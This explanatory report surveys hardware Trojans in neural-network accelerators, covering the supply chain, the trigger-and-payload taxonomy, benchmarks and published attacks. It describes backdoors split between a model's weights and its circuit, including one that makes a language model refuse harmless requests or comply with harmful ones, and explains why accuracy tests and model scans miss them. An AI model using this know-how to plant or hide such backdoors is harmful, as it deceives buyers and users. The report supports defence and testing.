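# Hardware Trojans in third-party neural-network accelerators, and which chip-testing methods can find them

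## What is a hardware Trojan, and how could one get into a purchased accelerator?

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to an electronic circuit, hidden from the people who will rely on it. The change may add or remove logic gates, or alter existing wires and transistors. Most Trojans have a trigger and a payload. The trigger is the condition that activates the Trojan, such as a rare value at the circuit's inputs or a certain number of elapsed clock cycles. The payload is what the Trojan does once activated, such as corrupting a result or leaking a secret. Until the trigger occurs, the chip works as its data sheet describes, so it can pass an ordinary acceptance test.

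A textbook example is a Trojan in a chip designed to encrypt all data before sending it out. The Trojan is a single multiplexer, a small switch that passes on one of two inputs. It normally passes on the encrypted data. When the trigger condition occurs, it passes on the raw data instead, and the chip transmits it unencrypted. The encryption unit still works, so an engineer who tested only that unit would find no fault.

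Neural-network accelerators are a newer concern. An inference accelerator is a circuit built to run an already trained network quickly and with little energy. It is either an ASIC, a chip fabricated for that one purpose, or a configuration of an FPGA, a general-purpose chip whose logic the customer sets up after purchase. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental attack split between a network and its hardware, and gives the usual reason for buying accelerators from outside suppliers. General-purpose processors do not meet the tight area and power limits of small devices, and firms that need custom hardware often outsource its design and fabrication.

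Machine-learning papers also use "trigger" for a mark in an image or text that a tampered network responds to, but "input pattern" is a better term for that mark. The fault in such a network is in its trained weights, so the network can misbehave even on unmodified hardware, whereas a hardware Trojan is part of the circuit.

### What an accelerator computes

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers passing through are activations. For the first layer they might be the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and for every later layer they are the results of the layer before. The weights are the numbers that training has fixed. To produce one output *y*, a layer multiplies each incoming activation *x* by its own weight *w*, adds up the products and adds a constant *b*:

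*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

Then it usually applies a simple function, such as replacing negative results with zero. With activations of 4, 5 and 1, weights of 2, −1 and 3, and *b* = 0, the running sum goes to 8, then 3, then 6. Each step, one multiplication and one addition to the running sum, is called a multiply-accumulate, and inference consists mostly of these.

An accelerator is fast because it does many multiply-accumulates at once, in an array of processing elements that each have a multiplier, an adder and a little storage. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs needs 262,144 multiply-accumulates. At one per clock cycle, a single element would take that many cycles, while a 16-by-16 array would take 1,024 if every element stayed busy. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a survey of attacks and defenses by Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), explains that the weights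 of a large network do not fit on the chip, so the accelerator fetches them from separate memory in an order the designers fixed in advance. It adds that accelerators generally do without conditional branches, and that their arithmetic units finish in a fixed number of cycles whatever the data.

Most accelerators also use quantization, which means storing the network's numbers with fewer bits. A common choice is 8-bit integers, from −128 to 127, with a scale factor. If the scale is 0.02, a weight of 0.731 becomes the integer 37, which stands for 0.74. The product of two such integers can reach 16,384, and a layer may add up a thousand products, so the running sum needs a wider register, commonly 32 bits.

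Rounding of this kind slightly changes every intermediate result, and networks mostly tolerate it. Lee and colleagues note that small random noise in the weights or inputs usually has little effect on a network's accuracy, though a flip in the top exponent bit of a floating-point number can have a large effect. Cipher chips are much less tolerant of errors, since one wrong bit in the key corrupts every operation that uses it.

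The last layer produces a logit for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest logit becomes the output. Suppose a road-sign classifier gives "stop" 7.1, "speed limit" 6.8 and "yield" 1.2. An error that lowers the "stop" logit by 0.2 doesn't change the output, but an error that lowers it by 0.4 changes the output to "speed limit". If the accelerator reports only the output and not the logits, the buyer can't see the smaller error.

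### From specification to chip

The design of an accelerator passes through several forms and usually several companies. It starts as a specification, which states what the circuit must do, how fast it must run, and how much power it may draw. Engineers turn this into RTL (register-transfer level) code, which describes the circuit's registers and the logic between them. Some of the design usually comes from third-party IP cores, which are ready-made designs from outside vendors. A core may be a small part, such as a memory controller, or the entire accelerator. A synthesis tool then converts the RTL into a netlist, the list of logic gates and their connections, and other tools convert the netlist into a layout, the drawing of every transistor and wire. A foundry makes masks from the layout and fabricates the silicon. Test and packaging firms handle the chips next, and an integrator mounts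 them on a board with memory and a power supply.

An accelerator built on an FPGA follows the same path as far as the netlist. The FPGA vendor's tools then fit the netlist onto the chip's existing logic blocks and produce a bitstream, the file that configures the FPGA to act as that circuit. The accelerator design never goes to a foundry, but a foundry made the FPGA, so the buyer has to trust both the accelerator and the FPGA.

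| Stage | What exists at the end of it | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Written requirements | Insiders at the design house |
| RTL | Source code | IP vendor, within its own core; design house |
| Netlist | Gates and connections | Design-tool supplier; design house; an IP vendor that delivers netlists |
| Layout | Drawing of transistors and wires | Design-tool supplier; layout contractor |
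| Fabrication (ASIC, or the FPGA itself) | Masks and silicon | Mask maker; foundry |
| Bitstream (FPGA only) | Configuration file | IP vendor; design-tool supplier; integrator |
| Packaging and assembly | Finished board | Packaging firm; integrator |

This division of suspects is fairly standard. In the University of Florida lecture *Hardware Trojan*, Tehranipoor (2021) assigns the threat to the IP vendor, the design house and its tools, and the foundry. Microsemi (2013), an FPGA manufacturer, listed threats to its own supply chain that included Trojans in purchased IP, in the chip design and in the masks, as well as modified design tools.

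The parties who could insert a Trojan differ in how much they can change. Whoever writes the RTL decides what the circuit does, and every chip made from that RTL has the same logic. A foundry receives a finished layout and has to fit any change into it. What the integrator can change depends on the contract. In the arrangement that Amgain and colleagues consider, the customer gives a trained network to an outside firm and gets back a working device, so one supplier handles both the weights and the circuit.

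### The golden reference

To recognize a malicious change, a tester needs to compare the accelerator with a golden reference, which is a chip, design or model known to be free of Trojans. Whether the buyer has one depends on which parties in the supply chain the buyer distrusts.

If a company writes its own RTL, uses tools it trusts and sends the layout to an outside foundry, it has to suspect only the foundry. It still holds clean copies of the RTL, netlist and layout. It can simulate the netlist to learn what the chip should output for any input, estimate the chip's expected power draw and signal delays, and compare microscope images of the silicon with the layout.

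A Trojan-free design may still produce a chip that contains a Trojan. Even Trojan-free chips differ somewhat from the predicted power and delay because of process variation, the natural difference between chips made from one design. To obtain a golden chip, one known to be Trojan-free, the company would normally have to take some samples apart layer by layer under a microscope. This is expensive and destroys the samples, and the findings apply to the remaining chips only if the foundry treated them all alike.

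If the company bought the accelerator as an IP core and the vendor altered it, the Trojan is in the RTL and carries through to the netlist, the layout and every chip. Comparing a chip with its layout or with another chip therefore reveals no discrepancy. These checks can show that the later stages copied the design faithfully, but not that the original design was free of Trojans.

The buyer can still check the accelerator against its written specification, though specifications describe what a core should do and rarely rule out everything else it might do. If the vendor delivers readable design files, someone can inspect them for suspicious logic without a clean version for comparison. The buyer can also run its own copy of the network in ordinary software to see what answers the accelerator should give.

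That software copy is an imperfect golden reference. For a standard cipher such as AES, the published algorithm fixes the correct output for every key and input, so anyone can write an exact model. Lee and colleagues point out that neural networks have no such standard, since architectures, number formats and patterns of zero weights all vary. They say this makes attacks harder, because an attacker must first work out which network a chip is running. Buyers know their own network, but they must also reproduce the accelerator's rounding and overflow behavior exactly before they can interpret a one-unit difference in an output. The documentation for that behavior, or a ready-made simulator, will probably come from the vendor they distrust. Even an exact model predicts only the chip's numerical outputs. It gives no baseline for power draw or radio emission, and a Trojan can leak information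 through either.

Other purchases fall between these cases or beyond them. A company that trusts its RTL but not its design tools can use the RTL as the reference for checking the netlist or bitstream. A company that buys finished accelerator chips without design files has to treat the vendor and foundry as a single unknown. A detection method that relies on comparing the chip with a trusted design may therefore work very well against a dishonest foundry but be unusable against a dishonest vendor, because the buyer has no trusted design to compare with.

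### The record of real cases

Few hardware Trojans have been publicly documented, and the main candidate is disputed. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, reported a hidden function in the ProASIC3, an FPGA from Actel (by then part of Microsemi) sold to military and industrial customers. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier (2012), *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, the function was in the silicon and not in any firmware. Anyone with the secret key could use it to disable the chip's security and read out the customer's design, and no patch could remove it from chips already in use. Skorobogatov and Woods called it the first documented case of its kind.

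Microsemi denied it. The trade news site Evertiq quoted the company as saying that the chip had "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security". In the fuller reply that Schneier reproduced, Microsemi acknowledged an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, but said that it was disabled in every shipped device and that only the customer's passcode could unlock it. The researchers answered that the same key worked across four of the company's product families, and that customers could protect the facility with their passcode only by programming a special fuse, which Microsemi had not told them about.

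Schneier also quoted an outside researcher who interpreted the function as a debugging feature. On this view, Actel may have bought the test port's design as third-party IP without knowing everything it could do, and no one need have intended harm. The researcher thought it highly improbable that the factory had added the function, because adding anything so complex to a finished design is prohibitively hard. Flipping one bit to re-enable a disabled function would be much easier.

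News stories nevertheless blamed Chinese manufacturers. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov denies that he and Woods ever made that accusation, and reports that Microsemi later reviewed the findings with them and confirmed that the function is the factory test interface. This hidden access was a serious weakness for a customer relying on the chip's secrecy, but neither side's account shows that an adversary put it there. Skorobogatov and Woods distinguished between a Trojan added by an adversary, a backdoor left by a contractor and an undocumented feature kept for testing, and conceded that an outsider examining the chip cannot tell which one it is.

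There is even less evidence of real-world Trojans in accelerators. Amgain and colleagues argue that their threat is realistic by citing the military FPGA as a documented backdoor, without mentioning the dispute over it. In the same passage they acknowledge a "lack of widespread observation of incidents for deep learning accelerators in the wild". The lack of reports is only weak evidence that accelerators are clean, because a successful Trojan would leave little to report, but it is no evidence that they are infected either. Researchers have shown that they can build such Trojans.

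Another explanation for the lack of reported cases is that attackers have easier options. Several reports from 2026 describe broader threats to AI hardware, but none concerns a Trojan. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) covers a study by Eclypsium, a firmware security company, on how tampering with the firmware and software of the machines that run a model could bias its answers. Eclypsium identified the host computer as the easiest target. The company's own account, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), presents the work as a demonstration carried out with NVIDIA, so it does not document a real attack.

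Other reports concern ordinary coding mistakes. In August the security firm runZero disclosed more than a dozen flaws in the small controllers that administrators use to manage servers remotely, and found about 86,000 such controllers exposed to the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. In December The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) described a flaw in the firmware that starts a computer, which lets an attacker bypass the check on which software may load. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) recounted a University of Toronto demonstration in which flipping a single bit in a graphics processor's memory cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. This did as much damage as many Trojans do, but the attacker altered data in memory and needed no malicious circuit.

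Counterfeit chips are a separate problem, but they show how easily the wrong part can get through purchasing. An FBI investigation between 2004 and 2006 found fake Cisco routers in American defense, finance and university networks, and the sellers seem to have wanted only money.

An owner who suspects the firmware can read it back, compare it with a signed copy and replace it, but reinstalling firmware does not remove a Trojan in silicon. FPGAs are an intermediate case, because a bitstream is a file, like firmware, but it defines a circuit. A malicious bitstream therefore counts as a hardware Trojan, but an owner who has a clean bitstream can remove the Trojan by loading it.

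## How do the standard trigger and payload categories fit an accelerator?

Researchers usually describe a hardware Trojan with a taxonomy that Ramesh Karri and three co-authors proposed in 2010. Earlier schemes assumed that Trojans enter a chip only at the foundry. The Karri taxonomy also allows for dishonest IP vendors, corrupted design tools and malicious assembly, and it sorts Trojans by five attributes:

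- Insertion phase: when someone makes the change (specification, design, fabrication, testing, or assembly and packaging).
- Abstraction level: which description of the chip they change (system, development environment, RTL, gates, transistors or physical dimensions).
- Activation mechanism: what sets the Trojan off, if anything has to.
- Effects: what the Trojan does to the chip or its owner.
- Location: which part of the chip holds it (processor, memory, input/output, power supply or clock grid).

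*Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023) defines the trigger as a Trojan's activation mechanism and the payload as its effect. If an IP vendor wrote the encryption-bypassing multiplexer into its RTL and a typed keyword activated it, the Trojan would be classified as design-phase, register-transfer-level, triggered by user input, information-leaking, and located in the input/output circuitry. Of the 56 Trojans that Karri's group collected, 12 had exactly this combination.

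By the group's criteria, a good taxonomy has a place for every Trojan (coverage) and separates Trojans that differ significantly in what they can do or in the countermeasures they require (resolution). All 56 Trojans fit into the taxonomy, across 17 classes. However, 38 of them came from a 2008 student competition in which every team attacked the same small encryption device, so the result is weak evidence about chips built for other purposes.

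### Trust-Hub and later versions

The competition Trojans went onto Trust-Hub, a website that has become the standard source of test circuits with known Trojans. Trust-Hub's *Trojan Taxonomy* keeps the five attributes and adds physical characteristics, such as the Trojan's size, how widely its gates are scattered, and whether it adds or removes gates or only alters something like the thickness of a wire.

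Other papers shorten or modify the scheme. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) keeps only the trigger and payload types, and separately distinguishes Trojans that add circuitry from those that substitute or remove it. *TrojanLoC* (2025), which describes a detector for RTL code, uses only the four effects. *Hardware Trojans* (Xiao, Forte and colleagues, 2016) adds a classification of adversaries. *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* (Shakya, He and colleagues, 2017) lists seven adversary models, one for each combination of untrusted IP vendor, chip developer and foundry. The adversary model is probably the best starting point for a buyer, because it determines whether a golden reference exists.

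Shakya and colleagues also counted the Trust-Hub benchmarks in each class. They found 79 triggered Trojans and 11 always-on ones. Thirty-five changed a circuit's function, 34 denied service, 24 leaked information and 3 degraded performance, with some in more than one group. The host circuits included encryption units, microcontrollers, and network and display controllers, but no neural-network accelerators. None of the Trojans was in a memory. The lack of memory Trojans matters because accelerators constantly move weights and activations in and out of memory, and several of the accelerator Trojans that Lee and colleagues survey tamper with this data in transit.

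The benchmarks have more basic problems too. *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB* (Krieg, 2023) checked whether 83 of them follow their specification, do something malicious, stay hidden, and survive synthesis, the conversion from source code to gates. Only three met all four criteria. Some of the Trojans worked in simulation but disappeared in synthesis, and others had triggers that apparently nothing could fire. The test was strict because a single fault failed a benchmark, even one that the developer of a detector could reasonably ignore. All the AES encryption benchmarks, for instance, came with extra files, modules or ports that a customer might notice. Triggers that cannot fire are more serious, because a test that fails to activate such a circuit has not missed a working Trojan.

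The small size of Trust-Hub's circuits is another limit. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) used 30 Trust-Hub netlists. The serial-port circuits have 215 to 273 gates, about as many as the 8-bit multiplier in a single processing element, and the rest have 2,115 to 7,204. Detectors trained on Trust-Hub may also learn the host circuits as much as the Trojans. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026) reports that two common types of classifier scored worse when the researchers left a whole family of host circuits out of the training data. An accelerator would be a new family for any of these detectors, so a high Trust-Hub score is weak evidence that a detector will work on one.

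### Combinational, sequential and analog triggers

Engineers also classify triggers by the circuitry they need. Jain, Zhou and Guin's *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection* divides them into combinational, sequential and analog triggers.

A combinational trigger has no memory. It watches several signals and fires when they all have the required values at the same moment. If there are *p* signals, and each independently has its required value with probability *q*, the chance of firing on a random input is

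*P* = *q*ᵖ

With seven signals and *q* = 0.1, *P* is one in ten million. A tester applying random inputs would need 1/*P*, or ten million, of them on average.

A sequential trigger includes memory elements, so it can wait for a series of events. It may count how often a condition occurs, or start a countdown the first time it occurs. Applying the correct input once is therefore not enough to expose it. An analog trigger uses a physical quantity such as the charge on a capacitor, which builds up when a nearby wire switches often and otherwise leaks away. Jain and colleagues note that testers can model an analog trigger as a sequential one, because it too needs repeated events or a delay.

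The trigger probabilities that Trust-Hub publishes vary widely. One serial-port Trojan has a listed probability of 1.59 × 10⁻⁷, another 8.47 × 10⁻¹¹, and one in an Ethernet controller 6.4 × 10⁻²³. At 100 million random inputs per second, the average wait would be less than a tenth of a second for the first, two minutes for the second and about five million years for the third. These figures may be unreliable. Krieg could not confirm that the group of serial-port benchmarks containing the first two works at all, and a solver that searched for inputs to fire such triggers failed in almost every case. Multiplying probabilities is also valid only if the signals are independent. If two of them can never have the required values at once, the true probability is zero.

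The signals in an accelerator are far from independent, because neighboring pixels tend to have similar brightness and each layer computes all its activations from the same inputs.

### The activation classes

The Karri taxonomy instead classifies triggers by where the triggering event comes from. An always-on Trojan needs no event. An internal trigger responds to an event within the chip, and an external trigger needs something to arrive from outside. Once triggered, a Trojan may stay active permanently or go dormant again.

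| Activation class | General meaning | In an inference accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | Active from power-up | The altered circuit takes part in every inference |
| Internal: time | A set time has passed, or a counter has reached a set value | Hours of operation, or the number of inferences completed |
| Internal: physical condition | Temperature or a similar quantity crosses a threshold | Chip temperature or supply voltage, both of which vary with workload |
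| External: user input | A command, keyword or data value arrives | An image, sentence or sensor reading submitted for inference |
| External: another component | A connected device sends a particular signal | Commands from the host processor, or data from separate memory |

Always-on Trojans are rare in accelerators because, according to Lee and colleagues, ordinary tests of the RTL or the finished chip are likely to reveal them. The exceptions they found affect only certain input images. A network's tolerance of small errors may also help hide an always-on Trojan, especially from a buyer who cannot read the logits or the intermediate results.

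Time-based triggers carry over to accelerators with almost no change. *FINN-Tro* (2026) describes one that counts inferences. A device that processes 30 images per second finishes a 10,000-image test set in under six minutes, so a perfect score on that test does not show how the device will behave a week later. Triggers that depend on physical conditions also carry over easily. Heavy computation heats a chip, so a brief test on a cool bench may not reproduce the conditions of a busy device in a hot car.

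Most published accelerator Trojans are triggered by user input, according to Lee and colleagues. Some activate on a single rare value or image (a combinational trigger) and others on a sequence of them (a sequential trigger). A second group of Trojans monitors the accelerator's control signals for memory accesses that depart from its normal schedule. The taxonomy does not clearly classify these. The trigger is external if the host processor caused the unusual accesses and internal if the accelerator's own controller did. This distinction matters to a tester, who can directly control what the host sends but not what the controller does next.

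### The four effects

| Effect | General meaning | In an inference accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Changed function | The chip computes something other than what its specification requires | Wrong activations, logits or answers |
| Degraded performance | The chip still works, but more slowly, less efficiently or less reliably | Late answers, higher energy use or faster aging, with correct arithmetic |
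| Leaked information | Secret data leaves the chip | Exposure of weights, user inputs, answers or encryption keys |
| Denial of service | The chip or one of its functions becomes unavailable | Inference stops, temporarily or for good |

The effects can overlap. A late answer is a loss of performance in a photo album, but in a car's braking system it may amount to denial of service. A Trojan that drains the battery reduces performance until the battery runs out, and then it denies service. Shakya and colleagues mention denial of service as an example of changed function in one part of their paper and treat it as a separate effect in another. The overlap is mostly harmless, as long as testers don't assume that ruling out one effect also rules out overlapping effects.

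Leaking information differs from the other three payloads because the accelerator can still give correct answers at normal speed. What counts as secret depends on the application. Lee and colleagues point out that in medicine the predicted class may reveal a patient's diagnosis, so an attacker could learn it without obtaining the scan.

### Conditions that depend on the content of an input

A trigger that depends on the content of an image usually needs the trained network to detect that content. A simple circuit can check for a keyword typed into an encryption device because the keyword is a fixed string of bits. With a sticker on a road sign, changes in light, distance and camera angle alter nearly every pixel. A circuit that checked for one exact value would miss most photographs of the sticker, but a trained network can recognize it in all of them.

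The Karri taxonomy counts keywords and phrases in the data as user input, and a sticker in a photograph is much the same kind of thing. However, the Trojan may respond to an activation that the accelerator computes from the photograph. The taxonomy defines an event within the device as an internal trigger, but it divides internal triggers into time and physical conditions, and an unusual activation is neither. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder case, in which the condition can arise in text that a language model has generated itself. The user's prompt need not contain the input pattern, so "user input" would be a misleading label.

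The same gap already existed for ordinary circuits. Jain and colleagues describe combinational triggers that take their signals from points inside such circuits, and these do not fit under time or physical conditions either. Adding internal data values as a third kind of internal trigger would close the gap for ordinary chips and accelerators.

Triggers need a further split, between fixed values and content. To look for a fixed-value trigger, a tester can study the netlist, find signals that rarely change, and search for inputs that change them. In an accelerator the netlist is not enough, because the weights and the typical inputs also determine which activations are rare. A value that almost never occurs with one network may be common with another. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2024) notes that manufacturers usually design accelerators before the network exists. A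 factory test can therefore examine the circuit but not the conditions that a particular network will create in it. The buyer has to repeat the test with the real network loaded.

These categories subdivide the standard ones, and there are precedents for adding them. *An Automated Framework for Board-level* (2020) adapted the chip taxonomy to circuit boards by keeping the general attributes and revising the entries under them. Shakya and colleagues split Trojans in the FPGA device itself into those that depend on the design a customer loads and those that do not. The same relationship exists one level up, between an accelerator and the network it runs.

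### Trojans split between the model and the circuit

A Trojan that is only partly hardware is harder to fit into these categories. In the HAMLOCK attack of Amgain and colleagues, altered weights detect the input pattern and the circuit changes the model's output. On trusted hardware, the altered model still correctly classifies images that contain the pattern. The later attack on language models splits the payload as well as the trigger.

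The word "trigger" is ambiguous in such cases. In the attack that Warnecke and colleagues built, the circuit acts only when the accelerator runs a particular network, and a separate input pattern then produces the wrong answer. A tester who reports that "the trigger did not fire" should specify which of these two conditions they tried to create.

The Karri taxonomy allows a Trojan to spread over several locations, but all the locations it lists are hardware. If the supplier stores the weights permanently on the chip, altering them could count as a change to its memory. If the same weights are loaded from a file each time the device starts, the alteration fits none of the listed locations. The attack is the same in both cases, so this is a gap in the taxonomy.

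The standard categories are also too coarse for an attack split between the model and the accelerator. A buyer can test the model on a trusted computer and find that it behaves well, then test the accelerator with a different model and find no errors. The wrong answer appears only when the altered model runs on the altered accelerator with the right input. Testing for that combination is a separate countermeasure, which justifies a separate class by the taxonomy's own standard.

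The simplest remedy is to add a location, "weights or software", that can be combined with the existing hardware locations. This is a bigger change than subdividing a category, because it extends the taxonomy beyond the circuit. The activation and effect classes could stay, with the refinements already described. The new location would also help classify Trojans in ordinary chips. Krieg considers a combined hardware and software attack more plausible than a purely hardware one, and one of the three Trust-Hub benchmarks that passed his review combines the two.

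The extended taxonomy still needs to be limited to attacks that alter a circuit. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) shows that an attacker can tamper with a model so that it misbehaves only on certain hardware platforms, by exploiting tiny numerical differences between them. As with a split Trojan, the buyer would see a model that works on one machine and fails on another. But this attack leaves the circuits unchanged, so it is not a hardware Trojan, and the taxonomy can omit it without being incomplete.

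### Payloads that lower accuracy

A single wrong block from an encryption chip proves that there is a fault. Neural networks make mistakes even on perfect hardware, so a Trojan could make these mistakes somewhat more frequent without any single wrong answer proving a fault.

Grimsholm, Westergren and colleagues, in *Tiny Changes, Big Drops*, call Trojans that do this gradually "accuracy-degrading", and report that theirs reduced a small image classifier's accuracy to as little as 15.2%. It is hard to say which of the four effects this is. The paper's abstract introduces the threat as denial of service, but IEEE's *Hidden Weaknesses*, a summary of the same research, contrasts it with denial-of-service attacks, which it says cause abrupt failures. The Karri taxonomy's "degraded performance" category is about properties such as power and delay, although machine-learning researchers often use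 "performance" to mean accuracy.

A Trojan that degrades accuracy fits best under changed function, because the accelerator no longer computes what its specification requires. The Karri taxonomy's description of that class mentions subtle errors that may be difficult to detect. But the class also includes Trojans that force one chosen wrong answer on a few inputs, and those require a different kind of test. Rahaman, Paria and colleagues separate accuracy degradation from targeted misclassification in *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses*, and the Karri taxonomy could divide changed function the same way.

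Some simple statistics show why the division is worth having. If a network's true accuracy is *a* and the buyer tests it on *n* independent labeled examples, the measured accuracy will usually fall within about

±1.96 √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

of the true figure. For a network that is 95% accurate, 1,000 examples give a margin of about 1.4 percentage points, and it takes roughly 1,800 to bring that down to one point. A buyer with an exact software copy of the accelerator can do better by comparing the answers one at a time. Without a copy, the buyer has to measure accuracy on a large sample and measure it again as the device ages. Neither a larger sample nor a later one would be much help against a Trojan that misreads only stop signs with a certain sticker, because the accuracy score would stay at 95% unless the sample happened to include that sticker.

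## What have published accelerator Trojans been shown to do?

Researchers have built accelerator Trojans that change a network's answers, in some cases almost every time the attacker wants, while altering very little of the circuit. Hardly any of the studies ran a hardware test, so there is much less evidence that these Trojans would escape one. Most of the papers call their Trojans stealthy, but the word means different things in different papers. Some researchers measured accuracy on ordinary inputs and found little or no change, some scanned the network for tampering and found nothing, and others expect a test to miss the Trojan because its circuit is small.

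The main studies all concern Trojans that corrupt a network's answers, although researchers have also built one that leaks a network's weights. In these studies, attackers needed the weights to force a particular wrong answer on selected inputs while keeping the other answers correct. Without the weights, they could still do a lot of damage, but less selectively.

### The first proposals

Clements and Lao (2018) presented *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* as the first work on the subject. Their attacker is in the supply chain of a chip designed for one trained network, and knows the network's architecture and weights but not its training or test data. The trigger is a single chosen image, and the payload changes some activations so that the network mislabels it. In software simulations on handwritten digits and small photographs, the attack succeeded at least 95% of the time.

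The Trojan changed none of the network's predictions on the test images, which Clements and Lao call "100% stealthiness". This is unsurprising, because the Trojan responds to only one image, which is outside the test set. They expected hardware detection to fail because the attack modified so few neurons, in one case 0.03% of a layer. But they didn't build the circuit or measure the area and power it would add.

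In *Hu-Fu* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2018), the attacker has more control because the same company supplies the accelerator and the software that prepares the network for it. The company can train a hidden behavior into the weights and add a circuit that switches it on. In one experiment the hidden behavior swapped two labels, and the network misidentified 92.6% of airplanes and automobiles as each other. On a dataset of faces the swap worked every time. With the behavior switched off, accuracy on the object images was 91.78%, compared with 91.79% for the original network. Li and colleagues gave the hardware less attention. They ran what they call a simple simulation and concluded that the payload would add almost nothing to an FPGA accelerator.

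In *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (2019), Zhao, Hu and colleagues criticized these threat models as impractical. They assume an attacker who supplies only the memory controller (the circuit that carries data between the accelerator and its separate memory) and knows nothing about the network or its software. A specially designed image triggers the Trojan, and still works after noise, rotation, cropping and scaling. The payload makes the network's answer wrong but doesn't control which wrong answer it gives.

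### Trojans that choose the wrong answer

Warnecke and colleagues attacked the Xilinx Vitis AI DPU, a commercial accelerator core, running on an FPGA board. Their Trojan stays idle until someone programs it for a particular network, so the attacker needs access once during design or manufacture and again after deployment, to extract the network and load the malicious data. The attacker doesn't need the original training data.

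The demonstration used a traffic-sign classifier. When a stop sign carried a pattern covering 6.25% of the image, the Trojan replaced 30 of the network's parameters inside the accelerator, which then reported a right-of-way sign 78.15% of the time. Replacing more parameters raised the success rate to about 83%, where it leveled off. The paper gives the 30 parameters as 0.069% of the total, which implies a total of about 43,500. A network of this type has millions of parameters, so 43,500 must be the size of one layer, and the 30 parameters are a far smaller share of the whole network.

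Measuring accuracy on ordinary images would not have revealed the Trojan. Quantization alone lowered accuracy from 97.43% to 94.49%, and accuracy stayed at around 94% with the Trojan active. The Trojan also added no clock cycles, so inference time did not change.

HAMLOCK, which Amgain and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, requires a supplier who handles both the weights and the circuit and has a few ordinary inputs for calibration. The researchers tested the attack on three image classifiers using four datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The simpler version of the attack succeeded on 100% of images containing the input pattern, and a more elaborate version on 93% to 100%. Without the Trojan hardware, the altered networks gave the attacker's answer at most 0.6% of the time.

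The altered weights reduced accuracy on clean images by up to 2.8 percentage points (from 71.6% to 68.8% on ImageNet). A buyer who trained the network could measure a loss of that size, but one who downloaded an already altered network would have no original to compare it with.

In their follow-up on language models, Amgain and colleagues assume the same kind of supplier. They tried to make the model refuse harmless requests, comply with harmful ones, or write negatively about a chosen topic. On the two models they tested for all three goals, the success rates were above 99% for refusal, about 82% for harmful compliance, and 90% to 97% for negative writing. On a model with 70 billion parameters, success rates ranged from 78% to 96%. When the model's own output contained the input pattern, it refused at least 99.7% of the time.

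The language-model attack had some effect on ordinary inputs. In the test with self-generated patterns, one model refused 10.4% of clean prompts on trusted hardware and 17.4% on the Trojan hardware. A buyer who ran the same few hundred harmless prompts on both machines could plausibly notice the difference. The altered weights also had a slight effect on trusted hardware, where one altered model refused 9.4% of prompts containing the pattern, while the original model refused 3.4%.

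### Damage without knowledge of the network

Two other studies from 2026 describe attackers who never see the trained network. In *FINN-Tro*, the attacker tampers with FINN, an open-source compiler that turns a quantized network into an FPGA accelerator. The compiler leaves the customer's network file unchanged and adds the Trojan while generating the circuit. Once the trigger has counted enough inferences, the payload alters the final logits.

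The researchers built six Trojan versions for each of two small image classifiers and ran them on a PYNQ-Z1, an inexpensive FPGA board. The worst version reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 92.96% to 10.12%, about the same as guessing randomly among ten answers. The mildest reduced accuracy on object images from 84.19% to 83.29%. At that level of accuracy, a test on 1,000 images has a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, so it could easily miss the mildest version but not the worst. The largest drop in throughput was about 3.5%.

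*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes a Trojan that makes the accelerator's arithmetic units wear out early. Transistors become slower with use, partly because holding certain voltages on them gradually makes them harder to switch on. Chip designers allow for this with a guard band, a safety margin between the time a signal needs and the time the clock allows. The Trojan rearranges existing connections so that some transistors spend more time at those voltages. The arithmetic is correct when the chip is new, but eventually the slowdown exceeds the guard band, and some signals arrive too late to give correct results.

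This Trojan is always on, and its effect class changes as it ages. At first it only degrades performance by slowing the circuit. Once the delays exceed the guard band, it also changes the chip's function. The attacker needs to know the circuit but not which network it will run.

In simulations of 8-bit multipliers, the tampering added 29% to 48% to the signal delay after four years, compared with normal aging. Heidary and Joardar assumed a guard band large enough for four years of normal wear. Accuracy therefore stayed roughly constant during the first years, then fell by as much as 64 percentage points by the end of the fourth. The average losses were 51 points for image classifiers, 26 for a network that classifies chemical compounds, and 14 for a language model. Heidary and Joardar suggest the language model may have lost less because its test was easy, with only two possible answers.

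These results come from circuit simulations of a 22-nanometer manufacturing process, and no one has aged a physical chip to check them. The simulations included random differences between transistors but assumed a fixed guard band, so an accelerator that slows its clock as it ages might avoid many of the errors.

### Scans for backdoored models

A backdoor scan looks for signs that someone has trained or edited a network to respond to a hidden input pattern. Some scans examine the weights or activations, while others only submit inputs and study the outputs. Such a scan cannot detect the Trojan that Warnecke and colleagues built, because the network outside the accelerator is unmodified, a conclusion they could reach without an experiment.

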